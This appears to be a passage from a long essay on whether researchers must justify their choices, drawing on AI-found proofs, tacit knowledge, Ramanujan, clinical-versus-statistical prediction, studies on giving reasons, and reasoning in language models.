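The core of the algorithm remained essentially what the model had found. It computes selected entries in the product of two long, thin tables of numbers. It starts from a 1982 method by Don Coppersmith, which breaks the job into a branching tree of small multiplications, and skips the branches that don't contribute to any selected entry. Alman and Vassilevska Williams rewrote this for non-specialists and replaced the model's own link between the table problem and the others with known reductions. They also derived a version that can answer requests for single entries as they arrive, and used it to refute three further conjectures for a limited range of cases. With Claude, they generated some slightly faster algorithms but left them out because they were much more complicated. *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM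 and APSP* (2026) followed the same month.

Understanding the algorithm therefore led to new results as well as a clearer account of the old one. It's less certain that a human had to understand it. The researchers used Claude throughout for help with writing and checking details, and nobody has compared their paper with what Claude produces when asked to simplify and extend the algorithm by itself.

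### What an unexplained result is good for

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, defends unexplained proofs in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He points out that mathematicians routinely rely on theorems they don't fully understand, including some major results whose whole proof no individual can absorb. He argues that if a computer has verified an AI's proof, building on it adds to what mathematicians can do. Nguyen also thinks that having more proofs than anyone can study may force mathematicians to decide what is worth understanding.

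According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026, and independent mathematicians had checked it by the next day. The hypothesis is a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, and mathematicians had already proved many theorems of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then...". They could now drop the "if" without following any of the proof. An unexplained result can be true and useful, much as the Go program AlphaGo could win with moves that puzzled experts.

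A proof can also be a starting point for later understanding. In a statement that thezvi quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge described the central idea in a few lines, relating it to an older argument for a simpler version of the problem. He predicted that others would massively simplify the proof. Klainerman says he would welcome an interesting AI proof of this kind because he could look for its essential ideas and build a broader theory on them. His own proof with colleagues that certain black holes are stable is well over two thousand pages long, and he can think of no more important goal than a shorter proof that shows why it works.

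Explanations can also come from someone other than the discoverer. In 2023 two computer scientists, Zander Kelley and Raghu Meka, proved a result about sets of numbers that contain no three evenly spaced members. Thomas Bloom and Olof Sisask, who held the previous record, were convinced within days and wrote an account in terms more familiar to mathematicians, as Quanta Magazine reported in *Surprise Computer Science Proof Stuns Mathematicians* (2023). Other ideas take much longer to pass on. Évariste Galois discovered the structure that explains why some equations have no solution by ordinary formulas, but the reviewer of his 1831 paper could not follow it, and it appeared only in 1846, after his death. Klainerman notes that Galois's theory transformed algebra, while mathematicians have essentially forgotten Niels Henrik Abel's earlier proof that no general formula exists for equations of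 degree five or higher.

A user who doesn't understand a result may also get less from it. The new algorithm lowers the exponent for a problem called Exact Triangle by about 0.0017. A standard reduction carries a third of that saving over to APSP, and a user can apply it knowing only that the algorithm exists. Someone who has followed the proof can see that the algorithm also solves a more general version of Exact Triangle, and can use that version to keep the whole saving.

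People also may not take the trouble to explain a result later. Klainerman recounts that on 6 October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated manuscripts at once, with little explanation of their central ideas. Hugo Duminil-Copin, one of the declaration's signatories, said that the release had "annihilated" his field. If people respond as they did to Thurston's work on foliations, many who could have explained the new proofs may leave the field before doing so.

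### From explained results to the next choice

Explanation could make choices more accurate without anyone having to justify a hunch, because researchers who understand why a method worked can better judge where to try it next. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had earlier tried a similar approach to APSP and 3SUM with a different algebraic identity and failed. They now know that the new algorithm works because its identity is sparse, meaning that each part of the calculation involves few of the numbers, and because many of the wanted entries share the same small multiplications. As a result, they know what to look for in other identities.

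They can also say where the method will probably fail. 3SUM and APSP have long had fast solutions in certain more powerful models of computation. Nobody knows of such solutions for CNF-SAT, the problem of finding values that make a logical formula true, so they expect it to need other techniques. Someone who had heard only that a fast solution to 3SUM had been found could have guessed that CNF-SAT would be next. These expectations haven't been tested yet, but they show how explaining a result can narrow the choice of what to try next in a way that reporting only the success can't.

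Good explanations can also mislead. Before the new algorithm, many theorists regarded the problem it solves as one of the most reliably hard in their field, with good reason: both 3SUM and APSP reduced to it, and the best available tools seemed unsuited to it. A laboratory head who asked for a rationale would have heard a convincing case for working on something else. This success doesn't show that she should ignore such reasons, because people rarely write papers about their failed, unexplained attempts on hard problems. The model didn't choose the problem on a hunch either, since it had been assigned to improve the cryptography.

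Gowers describes a research bet he lost. His group in Cambridge tried to get computers to prove interesting theorems by working out as carefully as possible how humans do it. The reason for that approach is easy to state, and other researchers could have used each insight. Large language models learned to prove such theorems without the group's insights, and Gowers says one of the main motivations for the group's work has disappeared. He had known this might happen, though not how fast, and he still thinks it is worth finding out how humans prove theorems.

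## Expertise that its holders cannot put into words

Gowers could state the reason for his group's approach in a sentence, but the approach still failed. Other researchers make good choices that they can't justify, even at length. If their skill rests on knowledge they can't put into words, a laboratory that accepts only stated reasons will lose some of that skill. How much it loses depends on how accurate such judgments are and whether a simple written rule would do just as well.

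### Polanyi on seeing a problem

Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who became a philosopher, introduced the idea of tacit knowledge, which is knowledge that a person uses reliably but can't fully state. He started from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell" (quoted in *Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge*). For example, most people can pick out a friend's face among a thousand others but can't say how they do it.

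Polanyi thought that choosing what to work on also depends on knowledge scientists can't put into words. In *The Logic of Tacit Inference* (1966), he wrote that no rules can account for how a scientist finds a good idea for starting an inquiry. He argued in *The Tacit Dimension*, in a passage that *more Meno* quotes, that seeing a good problem means sensing that facts nobody has yet fitted together belong together. If the scientist could say how they fit, she would already have the solution, so what draws her to the problem must be something she can't yet state. Polanyi linked this to the paradox in Plato's *Meno* that if you know what you are looking for, there is no problem, and if you don't, you can't expect to find it.

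The paradox is weaker than it looks, because people can often describe a solution exactly before anyone has it. Researchers knew what a faster algorithm for 3SUM would have to do decades before one existed. But Polanyi has a point, because the exact statement of a problem doesn't tell a researcher whether it is worth several years of work. The researcher can give some reasons for her judgment, such as that a similar method worked on a neighbouring problem, but they will be incomplete, and the part she can't state may or may not be sound.

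Polanyi accepted that intuition often fails. Mars Hill Audio quotes his reply that a method for guessing 10% above average in roulette would be worth millions. Such a method would turn a loss into a profit. On a wheel with 37 numbers, a winning bet on one number returns 36 times the stake, so £1 brings back 97p on average. Guessing right 10% more often would raise that to £1.07. A roulette player would soon find out whether she had this ability, but a researcher would not, because if she picks the better of two projects 55% of the time, she needs about 400 choices before her lead over chance is twice the standard error.

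### The laser that nobody built from the papers

Early in 1970, a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. It was fairly cheap, and someone who had built the simplest version could build another in a few days. The sociologist Harry Collins visited seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) reports that nobody he spoke to had succeeded from written sources alone, although several had tried and much had already been published. Those who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had exchanged staff with one. Two attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser failed.

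Sometimes the laser builders themselves didn't know what mattered. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise, which a British laboratory found impossibly difficult. Another laboratory filed the shapes roughly from templates, and an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both lasers worked. One researcher told Collins that he had four conflicting theories of how the device worked.

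Some of the missing knowledge was secret. One scientist said he always told the truth, but not the whole truth. Collins also chose a new, experimental field partly because unspoken know-how would be easier to see there. He later found a similar case. Russian researchers had measured how slowly vibrations die away in sapphire crystals, but Western laboratories did not repeat the measurements until 1999, some 20 years later. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) attributes at least some of the delay to a failure to pass on tacit knowledge.

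These examples concern how to build or measure something, not what is worth building. But the laser's inventors also had to choose whether to pursue it, and they went ahead although people had told them, in writing and in person, that the principle could not possibly work. A referee found their first article not particularly interesting, and the journal rejected it. A funder who wanted an acceptable rationale might well have stopped the project. However, nobody has counted the projects that continued despite similar warnings and should have been stopped.

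### Three reasons for not being able to say

In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Collins divides tacit knowledge by what keeps people from stating it. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could say but don't, because they want to keep it secret, don't realise that the listener lacks it, or haven't noticed that it matters. Somatic tacit knowledge lies in the body. For example, a physicist can write down how a cyclist stays upright, but a beginner can't apply the equations while riding. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community. Cycling through traffic takes a sense of what other road users expect, which differs between cities and changes over time, and people acquire it by living in a place.

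Requiring reasons has a different effect in each case. If the laboratory head's knowledge is relational, a good question may bring it out. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes nurses in neonatal intensive care who could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests were positive. At first the nurses couldn't say how. Researchers asked them about specific past cases and drew out a list of signs, some of them new to the medical literature and a few the opposite of the signs in adults. After checking the list with nurses at another hospital, researchers turned it into a training programme. The laboratory head's feeling that the Open3D team will keep its code clean may be of this kind. She would probably leave a box marked "rationale" blank on a form, but she might be able to give her reasons after an hour discussing the last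 three teams she trusted.

Somatic knowledge matters for choosing a project mainly when success depends on manual skill. Collective knowledge probably matters much more. A researcher learns which results her field is ready to use, or is tired of, through years of conversations and seminars, and this knowledge goes out of date. She can describe some of it, but not well enough for an outsider to judge as she does. It can also mislead her, because a community's sense of what is interesting includes its fashions.

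### Ramanujan

A famous example of strong judgment with few stated reasons comes from mathematics. In January 1913 Srinivasa Ramanujan, a clerk in Madras with little formal training, sent about 120 results to the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy, nearly all without proof. Hardy recognised some, proved others with difficulty, and was baffled by a few. He decided that these must be true, because nobody would have had the imagination to invent them. He was mostly right to trust Ramanujan. Bruce Berndt later worked through the more than 3,000 entries in Ramanujan's notebooks and found few serious errors.

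Some of the results that Ramanujan sent were wrong, however. He said he had a formula for the number of primes below any given number, and that its error would generally stay small however far one counted. In fact the error grows without limit. Another mistake concerned the sequence 2, 4, 8, 14, 24, ..., whose terms are the coefficients of x, x², x³ and so on in 1/(1 − 2x + 2x⁴ − 2x⁹ + ...). Ramanujan stated that the nth term is the whole number nearest to

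(1/4n) × (cosh(π√n) − sinh(π√n)/(π√n))

where cosh and sinh are functions built from exponentials. This gives the right answer for each of the first 19 terms. For the 20th it gives 7,336.52, which rounds to 7,337, but the true value is 7,336. Anyone who had checked a dozen cases would have been convinced, and only an attempt at a proof was likely to reveal the problem. Yet the formula is a very good approximation. Hardy, in *Ramanujan* (1940), called it one of the most fruitful false statements Ramanujan ever made, because it led to their joint work on partitions, the ways of writing a number as a sum.

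Ramanujan's example shows that a person can be right far more often than he can explain why, but there are reasons not to generalise from it. He did much of his working on a slate, because paper was expensive, and copied down only the results, so some of his reasons were probably unrecorded rather than impossible to state. He could also test a formula by calculating a few values, and see within minutes whether he was on the right track. He is also famous because he was right. Mathematicians receive many letters full of unproved claims, and few of the writers have his ability. Hardy could recognise Ramanujan's ability because he was able to check some of the claims himself, and he trusted the rest on the basis of that record.

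### Two conditions for trusting an intuition

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career demonstrating errors in intuitive judgment, while Gary Klein studied firefighters and other experts whose intuitions worked. When they wrote a paper together, they expected to disagree but mostly agreed. Both accept Herbert Simon's definition of intuition as recognition, in which something in the situation brings back a pattern from memory and the pattern supplies the answer. For this to work, the environment must be regular enough to contain reliable cues, and the person must have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them. In Kahneman and Klein's account, the person doesn't have to know what the cues are, just as a small child can recognise a dog without being able to say how.

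The table compares the nurses' situation with the laboratory head's.

| What intuition needs | Nurses judging infants | Laboratory head choosing projects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reliable cues | Early signs of infection exist | Some exist, since trained models predict outcomes better than chance, but they are far from decisive |
| Many cases | Many sick infants | A few dozen projects of her own, plus those she reads about |
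| Quick feedback | Blood tests and visible symptoms follow soon | Months for experiments, years for citations |
| Clear feedback | The infant has an infection or doesn't | A good idea can fail through poor execution, and measures of success conflict |
| Feedback on what she turned down | An infant she thought healthy may fall ill in front of her | She rarely learns how a rejected project would have gone |
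| Stable patterns | Infants change little | Methods and fashions change, and a successful idea uses up its own opportunities |

Research is also partly what the psychologist Robin Hogarth called a wicked environment, where people learn the wrong lessons from experience. His example was an early 20th-century physician who accurately predicted which patients would develop typhoid. He examined their tongues without washing his hands between patients, and so infected them himself. Similarly, a laboratory head who gives her favourite projects the best staff helps make her predictions of their success come true.

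By these standards, intuition about whole projects deserves only modest trust, and feeling certain shouldn't raise that trust much. Kahneman and Klein conclude that confidence is an unreliable guide to accuracy, because people can't tell whether an intuition came from skill or from somewhere else. Training in research doesn't necessarily help. In a study Kahneman ran with Amos Tversky in 1969, expert methodologists, including two who had written statistics textbooks, made poor choices when they picked sample sizes for realistic experiments by intuition, although they knew the rules for calculating them.

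Kahneman and Klein think that most professionals are skilled at some of their tasks and not at others. James Shanteau's 1992 review of expertise lists physicists and mathematicians among the professions with real skill, along with livestock judges and test pilots, but it covers whole professions and so doesn't show which of their judgments to trust. A mathematician quickly finds out whether a lemma was true. A machine-learning researcher who runs ten small experiments a week can learn which changes to a model tend to work, and her hunch about the next one may deserve a lot of weight even if she can't defend it. Neither kind of practice prepares anyone to choose a five-year programme, but people may trust her choice of programme because she was right about the experiments. An outcome-trained judge that has learned from thousands of comparisons has had far more practice than any researcher,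 but the outcomes it learned from are just as noisy and leave out the projects nobody ran.

### Formulas that beat the experts they imitate

Paul Meehl's *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts with simple formulas at predicting outcomes such as which students would do well or which prisoners would reoffend. The formulas were based on records of past outcomes and used only part of the information the experts had, but they were more accurate in almost every study. Lewis Goldberg, another psychologist, later built formulas from experts' own judgments, without using any information about who had been right.

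In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) used judgments by 29 clinical psychologists on 861 psychiatric patients. The clinicians saw each patient's 11 scores from a personality questionnaire and rated how likely the patient was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. For each clinician, Goldberg built a formula using the 11 weights that best reproduced that clinician's ratings, then compared both the ratings and the formula's results with the patients' actual diagnoses. For 86% of the clinicians, the formula was more accurate than their own ratings. When he built each formula from only 86 patients and tested it on the other 775, it was still more accurate for 72% of the clinicians.

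The differences were small. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, the typical clinician's ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the typical formula's answers 0.31. An equation that Goldberg took from earlier work shows where the difference comes from:

clinician's correlation = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

formula's correlation = G × Rₑ

Rₑ, which was 0.46, measures how well the best possible weighted sum of the scores predicts the diagnosis. G, typically 0.68, measures how closely the clinician's formula agrees with that sum. Rₛ, typically 0.77, measures how closely her ratings follow her formula. C, typically 0.08, measures whether her departures from the formula tend to be in the right direction.

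The part with C is the closest measure of tacit skill in these data, since it covers whatever the clinicians got right that no weighted sum of the scores could express. It added about 0.05 to the typical clinician's correlation. But she applied her own weights inconsistently, which lowered the other part from 0.31 to about 0.24, so she lost more than she gained. Tiredness, boredom and distraction probably explain much of the inconsistency.

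Averaging the ratings of all 29 clinicians was a better way to remove the noise. In Goldberg's study, the average had a correlation of 0.35 with the diagnoses, compared with 0.33 for a formula built to imitate it. Averaging cancelled most of the random errors but kept the part of the clinicians' skill that the formula missed. A laboratory could do the same by averaging separate judgments from several researchers, without asking any of them for a reason. This would take more of their time than a formula, and it wouldn't correct mistakes that they all share.

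### Why almost any sensible formula works

Goldberg's result suggests that each clinician had a good policy and applied it carelessly. Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan tested this by replacing the clinicians' weights with random ones. They kept only the direction of each score, meaning whether a higher value should make the prediction go up or down. Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), reports the average correlations with the true outcomes:

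| Prediction | Judges | Formulas imitating the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Weights fitted to outcomes, tested on new cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' grades, judges in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Students' grades, judges in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

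Random weights did about as well as the judges' own weights, or better, so the formulas didn't succeed by capturing anyone's subtle sense of what matters most. The last row is the closest to research judgment, because it concerns which applicants a psychology department would later rate as good graduate students. The admissions committee scored 0.19, although that comparison covered only 23 of the 111 students. Adding up test scores, earlier grades and the selectivity of the student's college, all with equal weight, gave 0.48. Weights fitted to past outcomes did worse than equal weights here, probably because they overfitted a small sample.

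The experts still contributed much, because somebody had to know which features to look at and whether each one should raise or lower the prediction. Dawes describes a study of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease in which expert doctors coded features of each biopsy and also rated the overall severity of the disease. The overall ratings had practically no relationship to how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the coded features predicted survival, so the doctors had identified useful features but combined them badly. They may not have been able to explain how they identified those features, since a doctor can recognise an abnormal cell without being able to define one. A formula can therefore use knowledge that nobody can state, as long as the expert can turn it into a number.

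Later studies mostly support Meehl, though experts often do as well as formulas. In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), Grove, Zald and colleagues analysed 136 studies of human health and behaviour and found formal methods about 10% more accurate on average. By Kahneman and Klein's count, the formal method was better in 63 studies, the experts were better in eight, and there was no difference in 65. Kahneman and Klein think formulas have their main advantage where cues are weak and outcomes uncertain, because people have trouble finding weak cues and applying them consistently. Choosing research projects generally means relying on weak cues to predict uncertain outcomes.

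### What the formulas say about giving reasons

These studies support explicit rules, but they don't show that experts can state their own. Goldberg fitted his formulas to the clinicians' decisions without using their explanations. When other researchers asked judges how much weight they gave each cue, the answers were often inaccurate. People tend to say they use many cues when a few account for most of their judgments. Goldberg's clinicians probably believed, as was usual in their profession, that they were responding to complicated patterns among the scores, but a weighted sum reproduced their ratings fairly well.

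An account of how someone judges research may not have to be accurate to improve her choices. If random weights work, a laboratory head who names the right features will end up with a useful rule even if she is wrong about how much each one influences her. She could score every proposal from 1 to 5 on the number of likely users, the strength of the team and the chance that the method works, and add up the scores. The rule helps because she applies it to every proposal in the same way. If she wrote a fresh rationale for each proposal instead, she could stress the team when she liked the team and the method when she liked the method.

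A rule doesn't have to be readable to offer the advantage of consistency, either. A neural network that gives only a verdict can also apply the same weights every time, although Tong and colleagues found that not every model is consistent in practice. So the evidence against unaided experts supports training a model on labels alone about as well as it supports written rules.

Kahneman and Klein say that a good formula requires, among other things, a reliable measure of success, a body of similar cases, and conditions that won't soon change. Routine choices among similar projects might come close to meeting these requirements. For a project unlike anything the laboratory has done, the formula may leave out the feature that matters. Meehl's example was a formula that predicts whether a professor will go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who learns that the professor has just broken his leg should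 overrule the formula, and can say why. It is harder to know what to do when a researcher feels that the formula is wrong but can't explain why, and the best guide then is her record on earlier occasions. People tend to notice a formula's mistakes more than their own. According to Dawes, a hospital stopped using Goldberg's formula for telling psychosis from neurosis because it made obvious errors, although neither he nor Goldberg knew of any clinician who had done better.

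## How having to give reasons can distort a choice

Having to give reasons can also change how a researcher weighs the considerations she can put into words. Writing out her reasons may lead the laboratory head to give too much weight to features that are easy to name, such as the novelty of PU-Net, even if nobody reads what she wrote. Or, if she expects to have to justify her choice, she may keep her opinion but pick the option that is easiest to defend, even if she writes nothing.

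### Features that are easy to name

Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, had 49 students taste five strawberry jams that trained experts had rated for quality. Before rating the jams, about half of the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each one. The others wrote down why they had chosen their university major. The students' ratings correlated with the experts' at 0.55 among those who wrote about their majors, but at only 0.11 among those who wrote about the jams.

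Wilson and Schooler think that analysing reasons makes people focus on the wrong criteria. A student who is asked why she likes a jam may not know, so she names something noticeable and plausible, such as its chunkiness, and then rates the jams by that.

The study was small, and The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making* points out other weaknesses. Most students tasted all five jams before writing about any of them, so they may have relied on what they could remember. In an early version, five participants wrote about each jam right after tasting it, and they agreed more closely with the experts. Students may also have adjusted their ratings to match their reasons, to look consistent.

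It's also debatable whether a student who disagrees with an expert about jam has made a mistake. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) used a better measure, how satisfied students later were with their own choices. They let students choose a poster to take home. Students who had first thought about their reasons tended to choose a different type of poster, and about three weeks later they were less happy with it than the other students were with theirs.

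Wilson and Schooler's second study is closer to choosing projects. They gave 243 students detailed information about nine psychology courses, and used the opinions of students who had already taken the courses as the expert view. One group wrote down reasons for and against taking each course, another rated how each piece of information affected their likelihood of enrolling, and a control group simply read the information. Rating every piece of information did the most harm. The students who wrote reasons gave the courses ratings that didn't differ reliably from the control group's, but they were less likely to register for the courses that former students had rated highly.

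This seems to conflict with the advice to score every proposal on a few features, which worked well in the studies that Dawes reviewed. But in those studies, someone had picked the features because they predicted success, and a formula added up the scores. The students rated every detail, important or not, and then had to form an overall opinion themselves. Wilson and Schooler suggest that rating every detail made the courses look more alike. A funder's form with 20 boxes could easily have the same effect.

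Experienced researchers may be less vulnerable than students, since Wilson and colleagues expect giving reasons to shift attitudes most in people who know little about what they are judging. Expert jam tasters have words for the differences they notice. Researchers, however, can describe methods and results much better than they can describe what makes an idea promising.

### Describing a face and then recognising it

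Describing something in words can also make it harder to recognise, an effect psychologists call verbal overshadowing. In 1990 Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler showed people a video of a bank robbery. Those who then described the robber in writing were about 25 percentage points less likely to pick him out of a lineup than those who did an unrelated writing task.

Schooler (2014) acknowledged that the effect was sometimes difficult to replicate, and he helped to plan a large test of it. Alogna, Attaya, Aucoin and colleagues (2014), in *Registered replication report*, describe how 31 laboratories used the original video and lineup. The first protocol mistakenly had participants describe the robber immediately after the video and then do a crossword for 20 minutes before they saw the lineup. In that order, describing the robber lowered correct identifications by only 4 percentage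 points (95% confidence interval 1 to 7). Twenty-two of the laboratories then ran the intended order, with the crossword first and the description just before the lineup. Describing the robber then lowered correct identifications by 16 points (95% confidence interval 12 to 20), and every laboratory found a drop.

The effect is therefore real, at least for faces, but describing a face may not damage the memory of it. Among people who failed to pick the robber, those who had described him were more likely than the others to say he wasn't there, and less likely to accuse someone innocent. Describing him may just have made them more cautious. The robber was always in the lineup, so refusing to choose was always an error. A laboratory head who became more cautious after writing out reasons would reject more good projects as well as more bad ones, which might be reasonable if most proposals are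 bad.

The difference between the two orders suggests she might do better to write her reasons, then wait a while before choosing. But changing the order altered both the delay before the description and the delay after it, so the experiments don't show which one mattered.

### How good a hunch has to be

How much a judge loses by relying on what she can name depends on how accurately she senses the rest. Suppose the value of an idea is

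value = v + t + e

where v is a cue she can name, such as the number of likely users, t is a cue she can sense but not describe, and e is luck. The three are independent. The cues v and t have a variance of 1 each and e has a variance of 2, so value has a variance of 4 and a standard deviation of 2.

If she judges by v alone, the covariance between her judgment and the value is 1. Dividing by the two standard deviations gives a correlation of 1/(1 × 2) = 0.5.

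Now suppose she adds her impression of t, which contains a random error with variance s. Her judgment then has a variance of 2 + s, and its covariance with value is 2, so

correlation = 2 / (2√(2 + s)) = 1/√(2 + s)

This is above 0.5 whenever s is below 2. So dropping the tacit cue helps her only if the error in her impression has more than twice the variance of the cue, which means her impression correlates with t at less than 0.58.

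The table also gives the chance that she picks the better of two ideas. If all the quantities are normally distributed, that chance is 1/2 + arcsin(correlation)/π.

| Error variance s | Nameable cue only | Both cues, equal weights | Both cues, best weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.50 (67%) | 0.71 (75%) | 0.71 (75%) |
| 1 | 0.50 (67%) | 0.58 (70%) | 0.61 (71%) |
| 2 | 0.50 (67%) | 0.50 (67%) | 0.58 (70%) |
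| 4 | 0.50 (67%) | 0.41 (63%) | 0.55 (68%) |

In the last column, she multiplies her impression by 1/(1 + s) before adding it, so she relies on it less the noisier it is. Weighted this way, her impression always helps, even when it is very noisy. A rule against hunches therefore helps only people who trust their hunches too much. Many people probably do, because people are bad at telling which of their intuitions come from skill.

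The best weights also show that giving more weight to nameable features isn't always a distortion. When s is 1, v should count twice as much as her impression of t. If she starts from equal weights and writing reasons raises the relative weight of v, she does better as long as v ends up counting less than five times as much as her impression, and worse beyond that.

The model leaves out any overlap between the cues. If good teams also tend to attract users, then v already carries some of the information in t, and she loses less by dropping t. The model also doesn't fully explain the jam study. Dropping t can lower the correlation only from 0.71 to 0.5, but giving reasons lowered the students' correlation from 0.55 to 0.11. The students probably neglected things they couldn't name and also gave weight to nameable features that had little to do with quality.

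### The option that is easiest to defend

A choice can also shift because of what other people will think of it. Simonson (1989) studied this in *Choice Based on Reasons* using the attraction effect, in which adding an inferior option to a set makes a similar but better option more popular. In one of his examples, people chose between a six-pack of beer at $1.90 with a quality rating of 65 and another at $2.80 with a rating of 75. Some people also saw a third, at $3.10 with a rating of 75. Nobody has a good reason to buy the third beer, and it doesn't help anyone judge whether ten points of quality are worth 90 cents. But buyers of the $2.80 beer can now justify their choice by saying that it is clearly better than one of the others.

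Simonson had 372 business students choose beers and cars from sets like this. He told some that their choices would stay confidential. He told the others that their names and choices would appear in a booklet for the class to evaluate, and that they might have to justify their decisions. The table shows how often students chose each option when the added third option made it look good and when the third option made its rival look good.

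| Option | Confidential: looks good / rival looks good | May have to justify: looks good / rival looks good |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $1.90 beer | 42% / 26% | 44% / 11% |
| $2.80 beer | 67% / 57% | 87% / 53% |
| Car with the smoother ride | 59% / 29% | 65% / 17% |
| Car with the better mileage | 69% / 31% | 83% / 34% |

The average swing was about 24 points when choices were confidential and 41 when students thought they might have to justify them. The swing was larger in the justification group even though students there rated their chance of having to justify a choice at only 4.2 on average, on a scale from 0 to 10.

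Simonson also expected people who had to justify themselves to favour compromises, meaning options in the middle of the range. On average, an option gained about 17 points when it was in the middle of a set rather than at the edge. In a pilot study with 147 students, the gain was larger among those who expected to justify their choices, but in the main study the difference was under 3 points and could be due to chance.

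Shafir, Simonson and Tversky (1993), in *Reason-based choice*, treat such results as part of a general pattern in which people make hard choices by looking for reasons that justify an option to themselves and to others. The need to justify a choice to oneself would explain why the attraction effect also appeared when choices were confidential. But Shane Frederick and colleagues reported in 2014 that the effect mostly disappeared when people saw pictures or tasted the products instead of reading numbers. Research proposals usually reach a committee as text and scores, so committees may be more prone to the effect than shoppers are.

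Suppose a third team proposes another network for filling in point clouds, which would cost more than PU-Net and produce less accurate results. This proposal shouldn't affect the choice between PU-Net and Open3D. But the laboratory head can now write that PU-Net "was the stronger of two proposals on this problem", and she can't write the same about Open3D. Tetlock's conditions for useful accountability wouldn't necessarily protect her from being swayed by this. One condition is that she doesn't know her audience's views, and Simonson argues that not knowing an audience's tastes drives people to use arguments that hold whatever those tastes are.

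In the two-cue model, ease of defence acts like extra noise if it is unrelated to value. Suppose s is 1 and a judge uses both cues equally, but also gives weight to a defensibility score with a variance of 1. Her correlation is then 1/√(2 + 1 + 1) = 0.5, no better than if she had ignored her tacit knowledge.

Sometimes, though, the defensible answer is also the better one. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) asked language models to attach a man's or a woman's name to words about careers and families, and ran similar tests for 14 other stereotypes. A score of 1 means every choice followed the stereotype, and 0 means no pattern. When Claude Opus 4.1 reasoned first, its average score fell from 0.59 to 0.18. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 0.13, compared with 0.41 for GPT-4.1. Reasoning made little difference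 to Gemini 2.5 Flash or Llama 3.3. There was no such reduction for neutral words like "cause", which tends to appear near words for bad things, so reasoning didn't weaken learned associations in general. It probably moved some models towards answers their developers had trained them to treat as acceptable.

### Tasks in which explaining did no harm

Studies have generally found that talking while working doesn't make people perform worse. K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon proposed in 1980 that thinking aloud during a task doesn't affect how well people do it, but that having to explain or describe particular things changes how they think. A later meta-analysis of 94 studies, with nearly 3,500 participants, supports both claims. Thinking aloud had no detectable effect on performance (a correlation of −0.03), but people who had to explain or describe what they were doing performed better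 than people who worked in silence. Both kinds of talking tended to slow people down, and the extra time may account for some of the benefit of explaining.

The meta-analysis and the jam study can both be right if explaining helps mainly where people can check what they say. Someone who explains a step in a puzzle may notice that it doesn't follow. A student who writes that she likes a jam for its chunkiness has no such way to find out that she is wrong. Choosing a project involves both kinds of claim. The laboratory head can check whether anyone has already done the work, but not whether the field will still care about the result in five years.

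A stronger claim, that people choose better when they don't consciously think at all, has not held up well. Ap Dijksterhuis and colleagues showed people 40 facts about four imaginary cars, one at a time and in random order. Of those who then solved anagrams for a few minutes, 60% chose the best car. Of those who spent the time thinking about the choice, 25% did, which is no better than guessing. The team called this "deliberation without attention".

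As The MIT Press Reader recounts, many other researchers couldn't reproduce the result. In a later experiment with almost 400 people, about 60% on average chose the best option, however much they had thought about it. In the original experiment, the people who deliberated also had to work from memory, unlike a laboratory head with both proposals on her desk. The failed replications remove one argument for trusting the unconscious with complex decisions, but they have little bearing on whether naming reasons distorts a preference, because these studies compared thinking with distraction, not choices with and without stated reasons.

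### Language models on the same kinds of task

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, took six tasks in which talking or deliberating had made people do worse and gave them to the language models of the time, with and without a chain of thought. These are some of their results for GPT-4o:

| Task | Answering directly | Reasoning first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deciding whether a string of letters follows the same hidden rules as 15 examples | 87.5% correct | 64.4% correct |
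| Recognising a face among five that fit the same description | 64% correct | 51.2% correct |
| Learning to sort ten vehicles when the pattern has exceptions | 2.9 rounds | 12.5 rounds |
| Spotting a contradiction between two statements | 51.4% correct | 94.3% correct |
| Judging water levels in tilted glasses | 38% correct | 40% correct |
| Choosing the best of four apartments, with a clear winner | 80% correct | 87% correct |

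Reasoning made models do worse on the first three tasks, where the answer depends on something hard to put into words or on exceptions to a broad pattern. On the others, models had advantages that people lack, such as a full record of every apartment's features, or they lacked the bodily intuition that talking disrupts in people. The vehicle task came from the experiment by Williams and colleagues in which explaining slowed people down. With a chain of thought, GPT-4o got no more than about eight vehicles out of ten right, the number that fit the pattern. But when the prompt told it to match the licence plates, which identified each vehicle, reasoning did as well as answering directly, so the harm came from what the model reasoned about rather than from reasoning itself.

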